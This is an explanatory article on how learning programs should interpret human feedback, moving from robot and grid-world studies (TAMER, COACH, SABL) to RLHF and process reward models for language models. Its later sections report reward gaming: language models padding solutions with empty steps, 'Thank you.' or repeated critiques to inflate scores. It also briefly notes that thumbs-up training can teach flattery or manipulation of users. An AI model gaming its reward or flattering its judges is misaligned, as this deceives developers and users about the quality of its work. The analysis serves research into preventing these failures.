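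A trainer watched the simulated arm with the target posture drawn over it and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was otherwise 0. The program learned every 5 milliseconds with a discount factor of 0.99. After less than ten minutes with the trainer, the arm matched the target posture most of the time, even with muscle signals recorded on a different day.

The learner's policy kept changing during training, but the trainer could always see the target, which gave them a standard that didn't rise as the arm improved. Their feedback may therefore have been close to a fixed reward for being in the right position, in which case there was no moving baseline to cancel and no hidden discount factor to match. The researchers did not measure whether the trainer's standards changed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

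The task had no ending for the learner to avoid. An arm that holds the right posture and keeps receiving praise is in a positive loop, but it is also doing what the trainer wants. The learner also had a short horizon in real time, because at 5 milliseconds per step, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward after about a third of a second.

Knox and Stone's grid-world robots did not clearly benefit from a task without an ending when they planned only around their current cell. Coverage was easier to achieve with the arm, because the program repeatedly went through the same recordings and practiced with each joint separately before combining them. The trainer therefore had many chances to judge the same few postures, which at least partly met the need for coverage.

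The program also stopped learning before the test, so fading praise could not undo what it had learned. Pilarski and colleagues warn that prolonged inconsistent feedback could damage a good policy, because the program tries more varied movements when the reward no longer matches its predictions. Switching learning off prevents this, but it also stops the arm from adapting to changes in its wearer's muscles or habits. The researchers would prefer a way to keep the reward consistent when the person gives less feedback.

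## Which reading of the feedback makes the failures disappear?

Trainers whose standards rise as the learner improves will find it hard to give the consistent feedback that Pilarski and colleagues would like. The alternative is to leave the feedback as it is and change how the program interprets it. A program that receives +1 can treat it as reward to accumulate, as the long-run value of the action, as evidence that the action was correct, or as the action's advantage over the current policy.

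| Reading | Method | Failures it removes | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to accumulate | Q-learning | None | Unlearning, switching and circling for praise |
| Long-run value of the action | TAMER | Circling for later praise | Unlearning, switching, and loops caused by outdated scores |
| Evidence about the correct action | Advise, SABL | Circling for later praise, and unlearning caused by fainter praise | Slow correction of outdated praise, and unlearning if the program misreads silence |
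| Advantage over the current policy | COACH | All three, if each judgment affects only the action it was about | Getting stuck on a mediocre policy, and circling if the program spreads generous praise over earlier actions |

TAMER is myopic, so later praise can't draw it into a loop. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* says that TAMER interprets feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. Under this interpretation, each action has one correct score, so TAMER treats fainter praise as a correction, as the TurtleBot did when it unlearned staying still.

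### Praise as evidence of the correct action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as a label that says "right" or "wrong". (The title has nothing to do with the training pattern of the same name.) Their algorithm, Advise, subtracts the number of "wrong" labels for an action from the number of "right" ones. If the difference is Δ and each label is accurate with probability C, the probability that the action is a good one is

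C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, is 0.7, one "right" label gives a 70 percent probability that the action is right, and three give 93 percent. The formula ignores the strength of the praise, so a faint "good" late in training counts as much as a strong one. The single weak reward the TurtleBot received would therefore have raised its estimated probability that staying was right.

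Advise still counts old feedback, though. Suppose the trainer at the fork praised the detour ten times early in training and has praised the short way three times since. Advise will prefer the detour until the trainer has criticized it eight times. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that methods of this kind, like TAMER, assume that feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy.

SABL, introduced by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, also uses silence as evidence. Its model assumes that the trainer judges each action, with a small chance of error, and then decides whether to respond. Some trainers mostly praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones. Suppose such a trainer misjudges 10 percent of actions, praises 90 percent of those that seem correct and punishes 10 percent of those that seem wrong. Praise is then 9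 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, and silence is about 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one.

This can bring unlearning back. With only two possible actions, two rounds of praise raise the odds that an action is correct from even to 81 to 1. Three silences then divide the odds by about 95, and the program switches to the other action. A trainer who goes quiet because the behavior has become a habit would cause this. A later version, I-SABL, estimates each trainer's habits during the session but assumes they stay the same. In one of Loftin and colleagues' studies, the trainer's style changed between the first half and the second in about 15 percent of sessions. The safe setting treats silence as equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so that silence doesn't change the odds.

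Loftin and colleagues used that setting in their main comparison, where volunteers taught a virtual dog to run toward rats that appeared from 12 points around the screen. SABL learned the complete behavior in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 percent for a program that averaged the feedback as +1 and −1, and 19 percent for one that also counted silence as 0. SABL and the first of those programs both ignored silence, so silence cannot explain the gap between them. Mistaken presses, which made up about 8.5 percent of feedback in the volunteer studies, may explain it. An average gives an action praised once by accident the same top score as an action praised ten times. SABL also kept only the trainer's last response to each action, so trainers could correct a slip. The dog's choice never affected which rat came next, so there were no loops for any of the programs to find.

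Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in two small video games, together with a learner that also received the game's own reward. The labels came from a program with a fixed answer key. In seven of eight conditions, Advise did better than converting the same labels into extra reward, although some of the differences were small.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the test with 26 people who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. On one board, learners that used people's judgments averaged 462 points, against 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. People accepted several ways to win, while the simulated teacher knew only one and marked other good moves as wrong. People were silent about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers told them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the average dropped to 447. Everyone watched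 the same recordings, so the experiment could not test whether people raise their standards as a learner improves. Ho and colleagues' experiments with responsive learners provide better evidence on that point. In those experiments, programs that took feedback as a sign of correctness far outperformed those that maximized it.

### Why the baseline drops out

The advantage reading doesn't need the trainer's standards to stay put. MacGlashan and colleagues start from a 1999 result by Sutton and others about how to improve a policy by small steps. Write π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s, θ for the settings that determine these probabilities, and ρ for the total discounted reward that the learner can expect. The direction in which ρ rises fastest is

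∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ is the direction of steepest increase as the settings change, and d(s) is how often the learner visits state s, with later visits given less weight. Following the formula raises the probability of each action in proportion to its value.

Now suppose the trainer sends Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any baseline that is the same for every action in the state. The baseline adds this to the sum for each state:

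−v(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) = −v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(s, a) = −v(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the good action becomes 1 percentage point more likely, the others become 1 point less likely in total. The baseline's effects on the good action and on the others therefore cancel out.

COACH turns this into an update after each judgment f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the step size. The learner takes action a in a fraction π(s, a) of its visits to state s, and dividing by π(s, a) cancels that factor, so the average update follows the formula for ∇ρ. When f is 0, the update is zero. The program also uses each judgment immediately and discards it, so a +2 from early in training is never weighed against a +1 from later.

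Feedback doesn't have to equal the advantage. The baseline can be the current state value, zero, or even a trainer's disappointment with a learner that has stopped improving. In the virtual-dog experiment, people punished a dog for a step that was no worse than its usual behavior. COACH could handle that if the same people would have lowered their feedback for every other step from that square by the same amount, but the experiment measured feedback for only one step.

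The cancellation holds on average but not for every press. Suppose a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0 are equally likely, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and a generous trainer adds 2 to both. The bad action now earns +1.5, so each time the learner takes it, the learner becomes more likely to repeat it. The good action earns +2.5, which raises its probability more. The learner still improves on average, but much more erratically.

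### The two-action example again

In the earlier example, the trainer praised only a switch from the bad action to the good one and never punished. A learner that stored the latest feedback for each action kept taking the bad action 40 percent of the time. Under COACH, the good action can only become more likely, because this trainer gives no feedback except praise for that action.

If the learner takes the good action with probability p, each +1 for it widens the gap between the two actions' settings by 2α(1 − p). With a step size of α = 0.5, p rises as follows.

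| Times praised | Probability of the good action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |

Repeating the good action earns 0, which leaves the policy unchanged. Because there is no score to decay, the actions don't become tied and the policy doesn't go back to choosing at random.

A trainer's reluctance to punish no longer causes endless switching, but it makes learning very slow. The trainer gives praise only after a bad step, and bad steps become rare. Praise also has less effect as the probability of the good action approaches 1. Reaching 99 percent takes roughly 5,000 steps. If the trainer also gives −1 for each change from good to bad, it takes only about 100, because criticism of a rare action changes the settings a lot.

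With punishment included, this trainer matches the theory well, even though they only compare each action with the one before it and never calculate a state value. The previous action was bad with probability 1 − p, so the good action earns 1 − p on average. The bad action earns −p on average. Both averages equal the actions' exact advantages.

### Comparisons in simulation and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three of the readings on an 8-by-5 grid. The learner started in one corner and earned 5 points for reaching the other corner on the same edge. It lost 1 point for entering any of the six cells directly between them, so the best route went around those cells. The researchers ran each combination of method and feedback 99 times and ended any attempt that reached 1,000 steps.

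| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own points | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Learned poorly |
| +1 for each correct action, plus the points at the goal and in costly cells | Failed, because it avoided the goal to collect praise | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Exact advantage | Struggled for most of training, and 14 percent of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29 percent of runs never improved | Learned best |

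Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the comparison supports COACH only to the extent that real trainers give feedback like the advantage. COACH was the only method to do well with both kinds of feedback that people might plausibly give. Its weak result on the task's own points came from a setting that stopped feedback from affecting earlier actions. When the researchers changed this setting, COACH reached reasonable behavior, though more slowly than Q-learning. The simplified update rule makes TAMER's result with advantages harder to interpret.

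The same researchers also trained the TurtleBot to perform five behaviors with a pink ball and a cylinder. Three were simple: following the ball, approaching it when far away and retreating when close, and hiding from it. The trainer built the other two from parts. In one, the robot learned how to behave around the ball and then around the cylinder, and was supposed to combine these lessons by traveling back and forth between the two objects. In the other, it learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder.

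COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed the two composite ones. The trainer was a coauthor who deliberately used the training patterns that COACH was designed for, and the paper reports no repeated trials or success rates. The experiment shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but it is fairly weak evidence that COACH did better because of how it reads the feedback.

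In the lure task, how far back each algorithm assigned credit clearly mattered too. COACH kept an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which older ones count for less. The trainer's strongest reward, +4, used a trace that still gave an action about 70 percent of its weight two minutes later, so one press could reinforce the whole approach to the cylinder. TAMER credited each press only to actions from the previous second. The failure to travel back and forth is more relevant to how the feedback should be read, because the robot forgot part of the ball lesson after the cylinder lesson, but interference between the two lessons could also explain that.

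The robot also used a modified update, which changed the preference for an action directly because this communicated the trainer's wishes faster. In the simplest such rule, the learner adds the feedback to its preference for the action it took, and the baseline no longer cancels. Suppose the learner takes the good action 20 percent of the time and the trainer adds 1 to every advantage. The good action then receives 1.8 a fifth of the time, for an average gain of 0.36 per step. The bad action receives 0.8 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.64, so the learner drifts toward the bad action. The cancellation argument therefore doesn't automatically cover the version of COACH that succeeded on the robot.

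### What the guarantee requires

COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. At the junction, the robot can collect 4 points or go on to a second room with 10. If it takes the 10 points only 1 percent of the time once it is in that room, going on is worth 0.09 points, and an accurate trainer will criticize going on. The robot then does so less and less, and has hardly any chance to learn what to do in the second room, even though the trainer has made no mistake. To get the robot to the 10 points, the trainer would have to depart from the advantage and praise going on, as animal trainers do when they reward a first step toward a longer behavior.

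The proof also assumes that the trainer knows the learner's policy, which real trainers can only estimate.

Shah and colleagues found that the COACH algorithm itself ignores the discount factor, γ. Their example has five states in a row, with the learner in the middle. Going left earns 4 points and then 10, and going right earns 10 points immediately and nothing more. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the trainer sends the points themselves as feedback, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left, even when the intended γ is below 0.6 and it should go right. The problem is smaller with advantage feedback, because the trainer has already discounted future points.

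Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, and keeps earlier actions in the trace at full weight. They prove that it converges under three kinds of feedback: the task's reward at each step, a label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, and the exact advantage. In simulations on their 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three. Its practical drawback is that later steps have little influence. With γ at 0.9, the 50th step has about half a percent of the first step's influence, so on a robot that makes 30 decisions a second, the trainer's feedback would have almost no effect within seconds.

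The proof for advantage feedback works because later advantages average zero if the learner keeps following its policy. E-COACH credits an action with all the feedback that comes after it, so this later feedback adds noise but no bias.

When a trainer praises generously, the feedback does not average zero. If the trainer's scores are a fixed function of the action, E-COACH climbs toward the policy with the largest discounted sum of feedback, as the proof for reward feedback shows. E-COACH then treats feedback as reward, just as Q-learning does, and the praise loops return. An eligibility trace that fades quickly limits the problem, and a COACH learner without a trace avoids it altogether.

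The proof for correct-action labels has the same problem. It assumes that a perfect learner collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on forever, so any wrong action lowers the total. This is false if feedback stops at the goal. One step from the corridor's door, with γ at 0.9, finishing earns a single 1, while stepping back and forth forever earns 0 and 1 in turn, which is worth about 4.7. The proof also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the feedback it receives, but the underlying theory guarantees only a local optimum or another point where progress stalls.

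Q-learning failed with praise for correct actions in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated grid but succeeded with correct-action labels in Shah and colleagues' simulated grid. Whether feedback stops at the goal may also explain this conflict.

### What Deep COACH does with old judgments

COACH uses each judgment once, which is wasteful when a neural network must learn from camera images and a person can supply only a few dozen judgments. Deep COACH, from Arumugam and colleagues, therefore stores each judgment with up to ten recent steps. At each new step, it draws 16 of these records at random and learns from them again. The store has no size limit, so praise from the first minute can still affect the policy at the end of training.

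To compensate, Deep COACH multiplies each old update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the trainer judged it. This can remove an outdated baseline. Suppose that early in training, in every 100 visits to the fork, the learner took the detour 20 times, for about +2 each time, and the short way once, for about +7. It now takes the short way 80 percent of the time and the detour 20 percent. The ratio is 1 for the detour, so each of its judgments keeps its original weight, and 80 for the short way, so its one judgment counts 80 times. The reweighted judgments still favor the short way by 5 points, the true difference in value, because both actions were judged against the same early baseline.

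This works only if the learner chose its actions at random with the recorded probabilities. Deep COACH always takes its most likely action, because Arumugam and colleagues found that random choices made its behavior too hard for a trainer to judge. They acknowledge that this departs from the theory. A learner that never tried the short way early on has no old judgment of it to offset the praise it received for the detour. The ratio also can't update the action value behind an old judgment, which depended on what the learner would have done next at the time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also includes replayed data among the cases where guarantees for changing rewards need extra conditions.

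Deep COACH also keeps its action probabilities nearly equal, so a few judgments can change its most likely action. The original COACH lacks this protection, and in the Minecraft experiments it sometimes got stuck repeating one action no matter how much feedback it received. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the simple model they used to map images to actions caused this, but the update rule can have the same effect. Criticism of an action that the learner takes 99 percent of the time barely changes the settings. In the two-action example, bringing the probability back to 50 percent would take about 100 such criticisms if the learner never tried the alternative.

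Deep COACH learned to walk to the gold block and to patrol the edge of the room, using fewer than 100 judgments and 10 to 15 minutes for each task. It had brief lapses near the end of the patrol task, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to updates from the stored records.

Deep TAMER, which reads the feedback as long-run value, also learned to reach the gold block reliably. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people trained it to play the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes, and in most cases it played better than its trainer. This reading can therefore work well in practice, though a short session may end before fading praise does any harm.

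### Comparing judgments made close together

*Pref-GUIDE* also removes the baseline, but does so by comparing judgments that a trainer made within about five seconds of each other, assuming that the trainer's standards hardly change in that time. Each group of ten judgments gives 45 pairs, and the program records which clip in each pair scored higher, counting differences smaller than 5 percent of the scale as ties. It then fits a reward model to these comparisons.

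This would fix the original mistake at the fork. The detour scores higher than the long way in early judgments (+2 against −0.5), and the short way scores higher than the detour in later ones (+1 against −4). The early +2 is never compared with the later +1, so the combined order is correct.

After the people had left, the researchers continued training the learners on the recorded feedback. With feedback from the 15 of the 50 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the method beat, in all three games, a reward model fitted directly to the feedback scores. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than that model in one game, a treasure hunt. Combining the 50 separate models by vote on each comparison gave the best results overall. Performance dropped when the researchers compared judgments from the whole session instead of from short windows, as one would expect if people's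 standards drift.

This approach removes only the slowly changing part of the baseline. Two clips a few seconds apart can start from different situations, and a trainer may expect more in one than in the other. The learner also still adds up the model's scores as reward, and comparisons between equally long clips cannot rule out a loop with positive total reward.

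## Do these failures appear when language models are trained on judgments?

*Pref-GUIDE* turns a trainer's scores into comparisons after the training session. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually ask for comparisons from the start. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers train a reward model to predict many of these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

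### What a comparison cancels

Most reward models assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b, for prompt x, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(x, b) − R(x, a)))

where R is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. As *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A judge's standard is an amount of this kind if it applies equally to both answers. Someone who expects more from a chatbot each year can therefore keep making the same choices.

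Ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, lack this protection. Suppose a user presses thumbs-up for any answer that is better than expected. An answer worth 5 gets a thumbs-up when the user expects 3. A year later, an answer worth 8 gets a thumbs-down because the user now expects 9. A reward model fitted to both ratings will rank the worse answer higher, which is the mistake the learner made at the fork. The experiments on changing standards used virtual dogs and Atari players, so they don't show how strong this effect is for chatbots. Training on thumbs-up can also teach the model to flatter or manipulate users into approving. This is a separate risk because the model is then changing its judges, whereas in the example the user's standard changes by itself.

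Comparisons remove some, but not all, of the feedback's dependence on the model's ability. A coding assistant may be better off with a simple plan until it can carry out an ambitious one, so an old comparison that favored the simple plan can be wrong for the current model.

Some training algorithms deliberately reintroduce policy dependence. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trains a language model with a signal equal to the estimated probability that the model's answer beats another of its own answers, minus one half. An answer with an 80 percent chance of winning gets +0.3. Once the model has improved, the same answer may have only a 40 percent chance and get −0.1. The sign flips as it did for the detour, but the algorithm recalculates the signal for each update, as COACH assumes its trainer does, so it never compares an early signal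 with a later one.

### Old judgments of a changed model

RLHF also has a problem with outdated judgments, even when the judges' standards don't change. The reward model is trained on people's judgments of the original model's answers, but training gradually produces other kinds of answers, which the reward model may score incorrectly. The result is what researchers call overoptimization, where the reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

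More judgments of the original model's answers would not necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited data, a reward model can be less accurate on the new answers than it could be. A reward model is generally too simple to match human judgment everywhere. Training makes it as accurate as possible on the answers in the data, but a different fit would usually suit the new answers better.

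Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current model's output. The weight is the probability that the current model would write both answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current model is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times as much. Deep COACH uses a similar ratio to correct old updates to the policy, but here it corrects the reward model. These ratios can be enormous for whole answers, so in their language experiments the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. This reduces a weight of a million to about 1.01, which keeps the fit stable but brings back some of the bias.

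In a summarization task, a small language model trained in the usual way beat reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time. A method that refit the reward model twice during training raised this to 73.6 percent. Part of the gain came from a second change, which was to measure the model's drift from its latest version instead of from the original. In a test with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward model.

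Most of these experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and one used a commercial language model. Neither applies a stricter standard as the learner improves, so the failure cannot be due to declining praise. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training when the reward model keeps adapting to the current model's answers.

### Does it help to collect fresh judgments?

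The more direct remedy is to ask for new comparisons of the current model's answers, which many developers do in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds, using a language model of 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each round, a much larger reward model compared pairs of the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new, smaller reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model again.

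Overoptimization shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried, and most methods improved little after the third. The best results came from fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds, not only the latest.

This result is consistent with the fork example, where combining old and new judgments caused the failure, because each comparison here judged two answers by the same standard and the simulated judge's preferences never changed. The result does not support pooling years of thumbs-up ratings from people whose expectations have risen.

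Fresh judgments repaired the reward model more easily than they repaired the language model's behavior. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but limited how far the model could improve.

Asghari and colleagues update both models after every 64 prompts instead of after a long round. For each prompt, their algorithm generates 16 answers and requests a comparison of the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, measured by how much 100 versions of the reward estimate disagree. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. The reduction comes from combining fresh judgments with careful selection of pairs. The researchers also predict, by extrapolation,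 that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion.

The judge was again a program, although Asghari and colleagues had trained it on real human feedback. The experiment therefore shows the value of choosing well which answers to ask about, but not what happens when the same people judge a model for months and come to expect more of it.

Frequent updates also carry their own risk. Earlier algorithms of this type improved for a while and then became much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal. In COACH, this constant would cancel out on average. It may not cancel here because the algorithm also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, which are not a random sample. The collapse resembles unlearning, but there is no evidence that fading approval caused it.

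### A conversation treated as separate steps

Standard RLHF prevents a model from circling for praise across a conversation because it treats each answer as a complete episode with one score. The model cannot earn more by prolonging the conversation. A reward model may still overrate long answers, a common form of overoptimization, but that is an error in the single score.

Knox and colleagues find this arrangement odd for systems such as ChatGPT, which hold conversations of many turns. An answer affects what the user asks next, so ignoring later turns should normally hurt performance. The developers had in effect set the discount factor to 0 without explaining why. They could not have inferred the discount factor from the comparisons, because if each recording lasts one step, its total reward has only one term, and every discount factor leads to the same reward function.

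Knox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the people making the comparisons had already taken the future into account. Someone may prefer a clarifying question to a quick guess because the question will lead to a better answer later. If people judge this way, the learned scores approximate the optimal advantage, for which the discount factor doesn't matter. Developers may therefore have trained chatbots on an advantage function by accident. The code would be the same whether the scores were interpreted as rewards or advantages, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

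Comparisons can leave a constant error in the scores, as they did in the grid worlds. This error would start to matter if developers added up the same scores over a whole conversation. If the best answer in each turn scored 0.5 instead of 0, a model would earn 0.5 for solving the user's problem in one turn and 3 for spreading the solution over six.

Knox and colleagues did not run an experiment with language models, so this account relies on the grid-world evidence about how people choose. They suggest that developers who want a reward for long conversations should fit one on the assumption that people compare advantages. The known method recalculates an approximate optimal advantage every time the reward estimate changes, which is hard in a task as complex as conversation. Asghari and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work and suggest adding a second model that predicts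 later rewards.

### When every step of reasoning earns a score

Language models often solve a mathematics problem in many written steps. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the finished answer. If training adds up the step scores and most of them are positive, writing more steps brings more reward.

Language models come closest to a positive loop when they repeat a useless step that the process reward model scores about the same each time. In the usual formal description, given for example in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the state is the partial solution, so a model that keeps writing never returns to an earlier state. But each repetition still earns reward, just as pacing in the corridor did.

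Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and adding a score for each step from a process reward model. The model learned to write very short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the sensible steps at the beginning scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while later steps such as "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The process reward model scored empty steps lower than useful ones, but they still added to the total, and the whole solution collected over 146 points. A correct final answer was worth 5 points, so about 40 empty steps at 0.13 each would earn more than solving the problem.

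The model solved 24.9 percent of the test problems before this training. Rewarding only correct answers raised the figure to 30.6 percent. With step scores added, accuracy was 11.2 percent after the first pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose points but never gain them. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each score and drops the last step's score. Suppose four useful steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model then adds ten empty steps at 0.15 each. With a threshold of 0.5 for Clip, the totals are as follows.

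| Method | Four useful steps | With ten empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Clip | 0 | −3.5 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clip resembles a trainer who only criticizes, because it never gives a step a positive reward, but here the model is also rewarded for a correct answer, so it still has a reason to reach one. Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's score. From any step onward, these differences add up to that step's own score, so training favors steps that score well themselves, regardless of how later steps score. The reward for a correct final answer still applies to the whole solution.

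Using both corrections together gave an accuracy of 31.4 percent, which repaired the damage but was less than one percentage point better than rewarding correct answers alone. The labels for the process reward model were generated automatically. A language model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

### Scoring progress instead of quality

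Another approach scores each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. Restating the problem usually leaves that chance unchanged, so it gets a score of about 0 however often the model does it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures the change for a separate, frozen model called the prover. Measuring it for the model in training would add nothing, because policy-gradient methods already work out that model's own advantages from the final results.

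The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so both give scores near 0 to good and bad steps. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters trained with these step scores became over 7 percent more accurate than with a reward model that scored only finished solutions, and they needed about a sixth as much training data to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

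The models in training became better than their provers within a few updates, but the step scores kept helping. This fits the finding that a learner can safely use advantages measured against a fixed policy, even a poor one. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover during training to help more, but they could not test this.

They also tried using the prover's chance of success after a step as the step's score, without subtracting its chance before the step. The model then began many solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step achieved nothing, but it earned a positive score because the prover could still solve many of the problems after it. In the researchers' examples, the model wrote the phrase only once, at the start, so this was not a loop. The failure is closer to the effect of a generous trainer on COACH. That effect cancels out on average, but a model that samples only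 some of the possible steps can settle on a useless habit first.

The labels here came from checking final answers automatically, with no human judgments of the steps.

### Step scores based on human labels

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues tested step scores based on human judgments. They fitted a process reward model to PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked whether each step was correct, not whether it was an improvement. Because the labels were made before this training began, the experiment tests the effect of a program adding up human judgments while the judges' standards stay fixed.

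With plain sums, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. In one recorded solution, the first three steps were planning and received high scores, but several of the following steps contained mistakes. The sum gave the planning steps much of the credit, so training pushed the model to plan without solving anything.

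Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step. Extra steps can never raise this value, and in the padded solution above it falls from 0.8 to 0.15. With this change, training remained stable for over 200 steps, and the best version averaged 49.3 on the tests, about the same as a model trained only on checked final answers (48.3).

At around step 270, the model still began to exploit the scores by answering with "Thank you." or nothing at all, which received high scores. The researchers attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The minimum may also have contributed, because every additional step is another chance to receive a low score.

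The way the algorithm subtracts a baseline can create a similar bias. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score from every step, solutions with more steps lost more points, and the model learned to write one very long step. The subtraction would have been harmless if every solution had the same number of steps.

Adding checked answers for about a tenth of the problems made training more stable and raised the average to 53.3, although most of this further gain came from one of the five tests. With checked answers, training on the plain sum still collapsed at step 25, and training on the minimum could also fail. In a run with doubled step scores, long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer began to receive full credit, and training collapsed within five updates.

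The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites this work when it names simply adding up step scores as a main cause of failures with them. But changing how the scores are combined cannot correct the scores themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still warns that a model may learn to write steps that sound right while becoming less reliable.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same kind of repetition in a reward model that writes critiques of answers and earns reward when they resemble critiques by people. The researchers first measured resemblance by how many of the human points the model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward for resemblance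 rose while its judgments of the answers got worse. The researchers then had the program that measures resemblance check for repeated arguments before giving a score.

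## What does this imply for specifying objectives through human evaluation?

Cheng and colleagues changed what a language model learned from human judgments by changing only how the program combined the scores for each step. The people who marked the steps had not specified a method for combining them. More generally, a judgment specifies an objective only together with a model of how the person produced the judgment. A program that treats praise as reward has such a model too, even if its developers never wrote it down.

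### One record, three objectives

Suppose a program has stored a single record from the fork, in which the learner took the detour and the trainer gave +1. The learner was then taking the long way 40 percent of the time and the detour 60 percent, so the state value was 4. The detour is worth 5, so its advantage was +1.

| Reading | Meaning of the +1 | What the program tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The detour earns 1 point every time | Collect as many points as possible, if necessary by coming back to the fork |
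| Correct action | The detour is probably the right choice | Take the detour at the fork |
| Advantage | The detour was 1 point better than the learner's average at the time | Take the detour more often than before |

The program gains by returning to the fork only if it treats the feedback as reward. If it treats the feedback as a label for the correct action, it learns to take the detour, even though the untried short way is worth twice as much. If it treats the feedback as an advantage, the feedback doesn't rule out the short way, but it applies only to the policy that the trainer was judging.

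Now add a second record from later in training, when the learner takes the short way 80 percent of the time and the detour 20 percent. The trainer gives the short way +1. Under the reward and correct-action readings, the two routes are tied. Under the advantage reading, a program that also recorded the learner's policy can separate them:

1 = Q(detour) − [0.4 Q(long way) + 0.6 Q(detour)] = 0.4 [Q(detour) − Q(long way)]

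1 = Q(short way) − [0.2 Q(detour) + 0.8 Q(short way)] = 0.2 [Q(short way) − Q(detour)]

The detour is therefore worth 2.5 points more than the long way, and the short way is worth 5 points more than the detour. Both differences are correct. Real trainers don't give exact advantages, but here the sign alone would give the right order because the learner chose between only two routes each time. Praise for one route means it was better than the other.

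### Feedback as a choice

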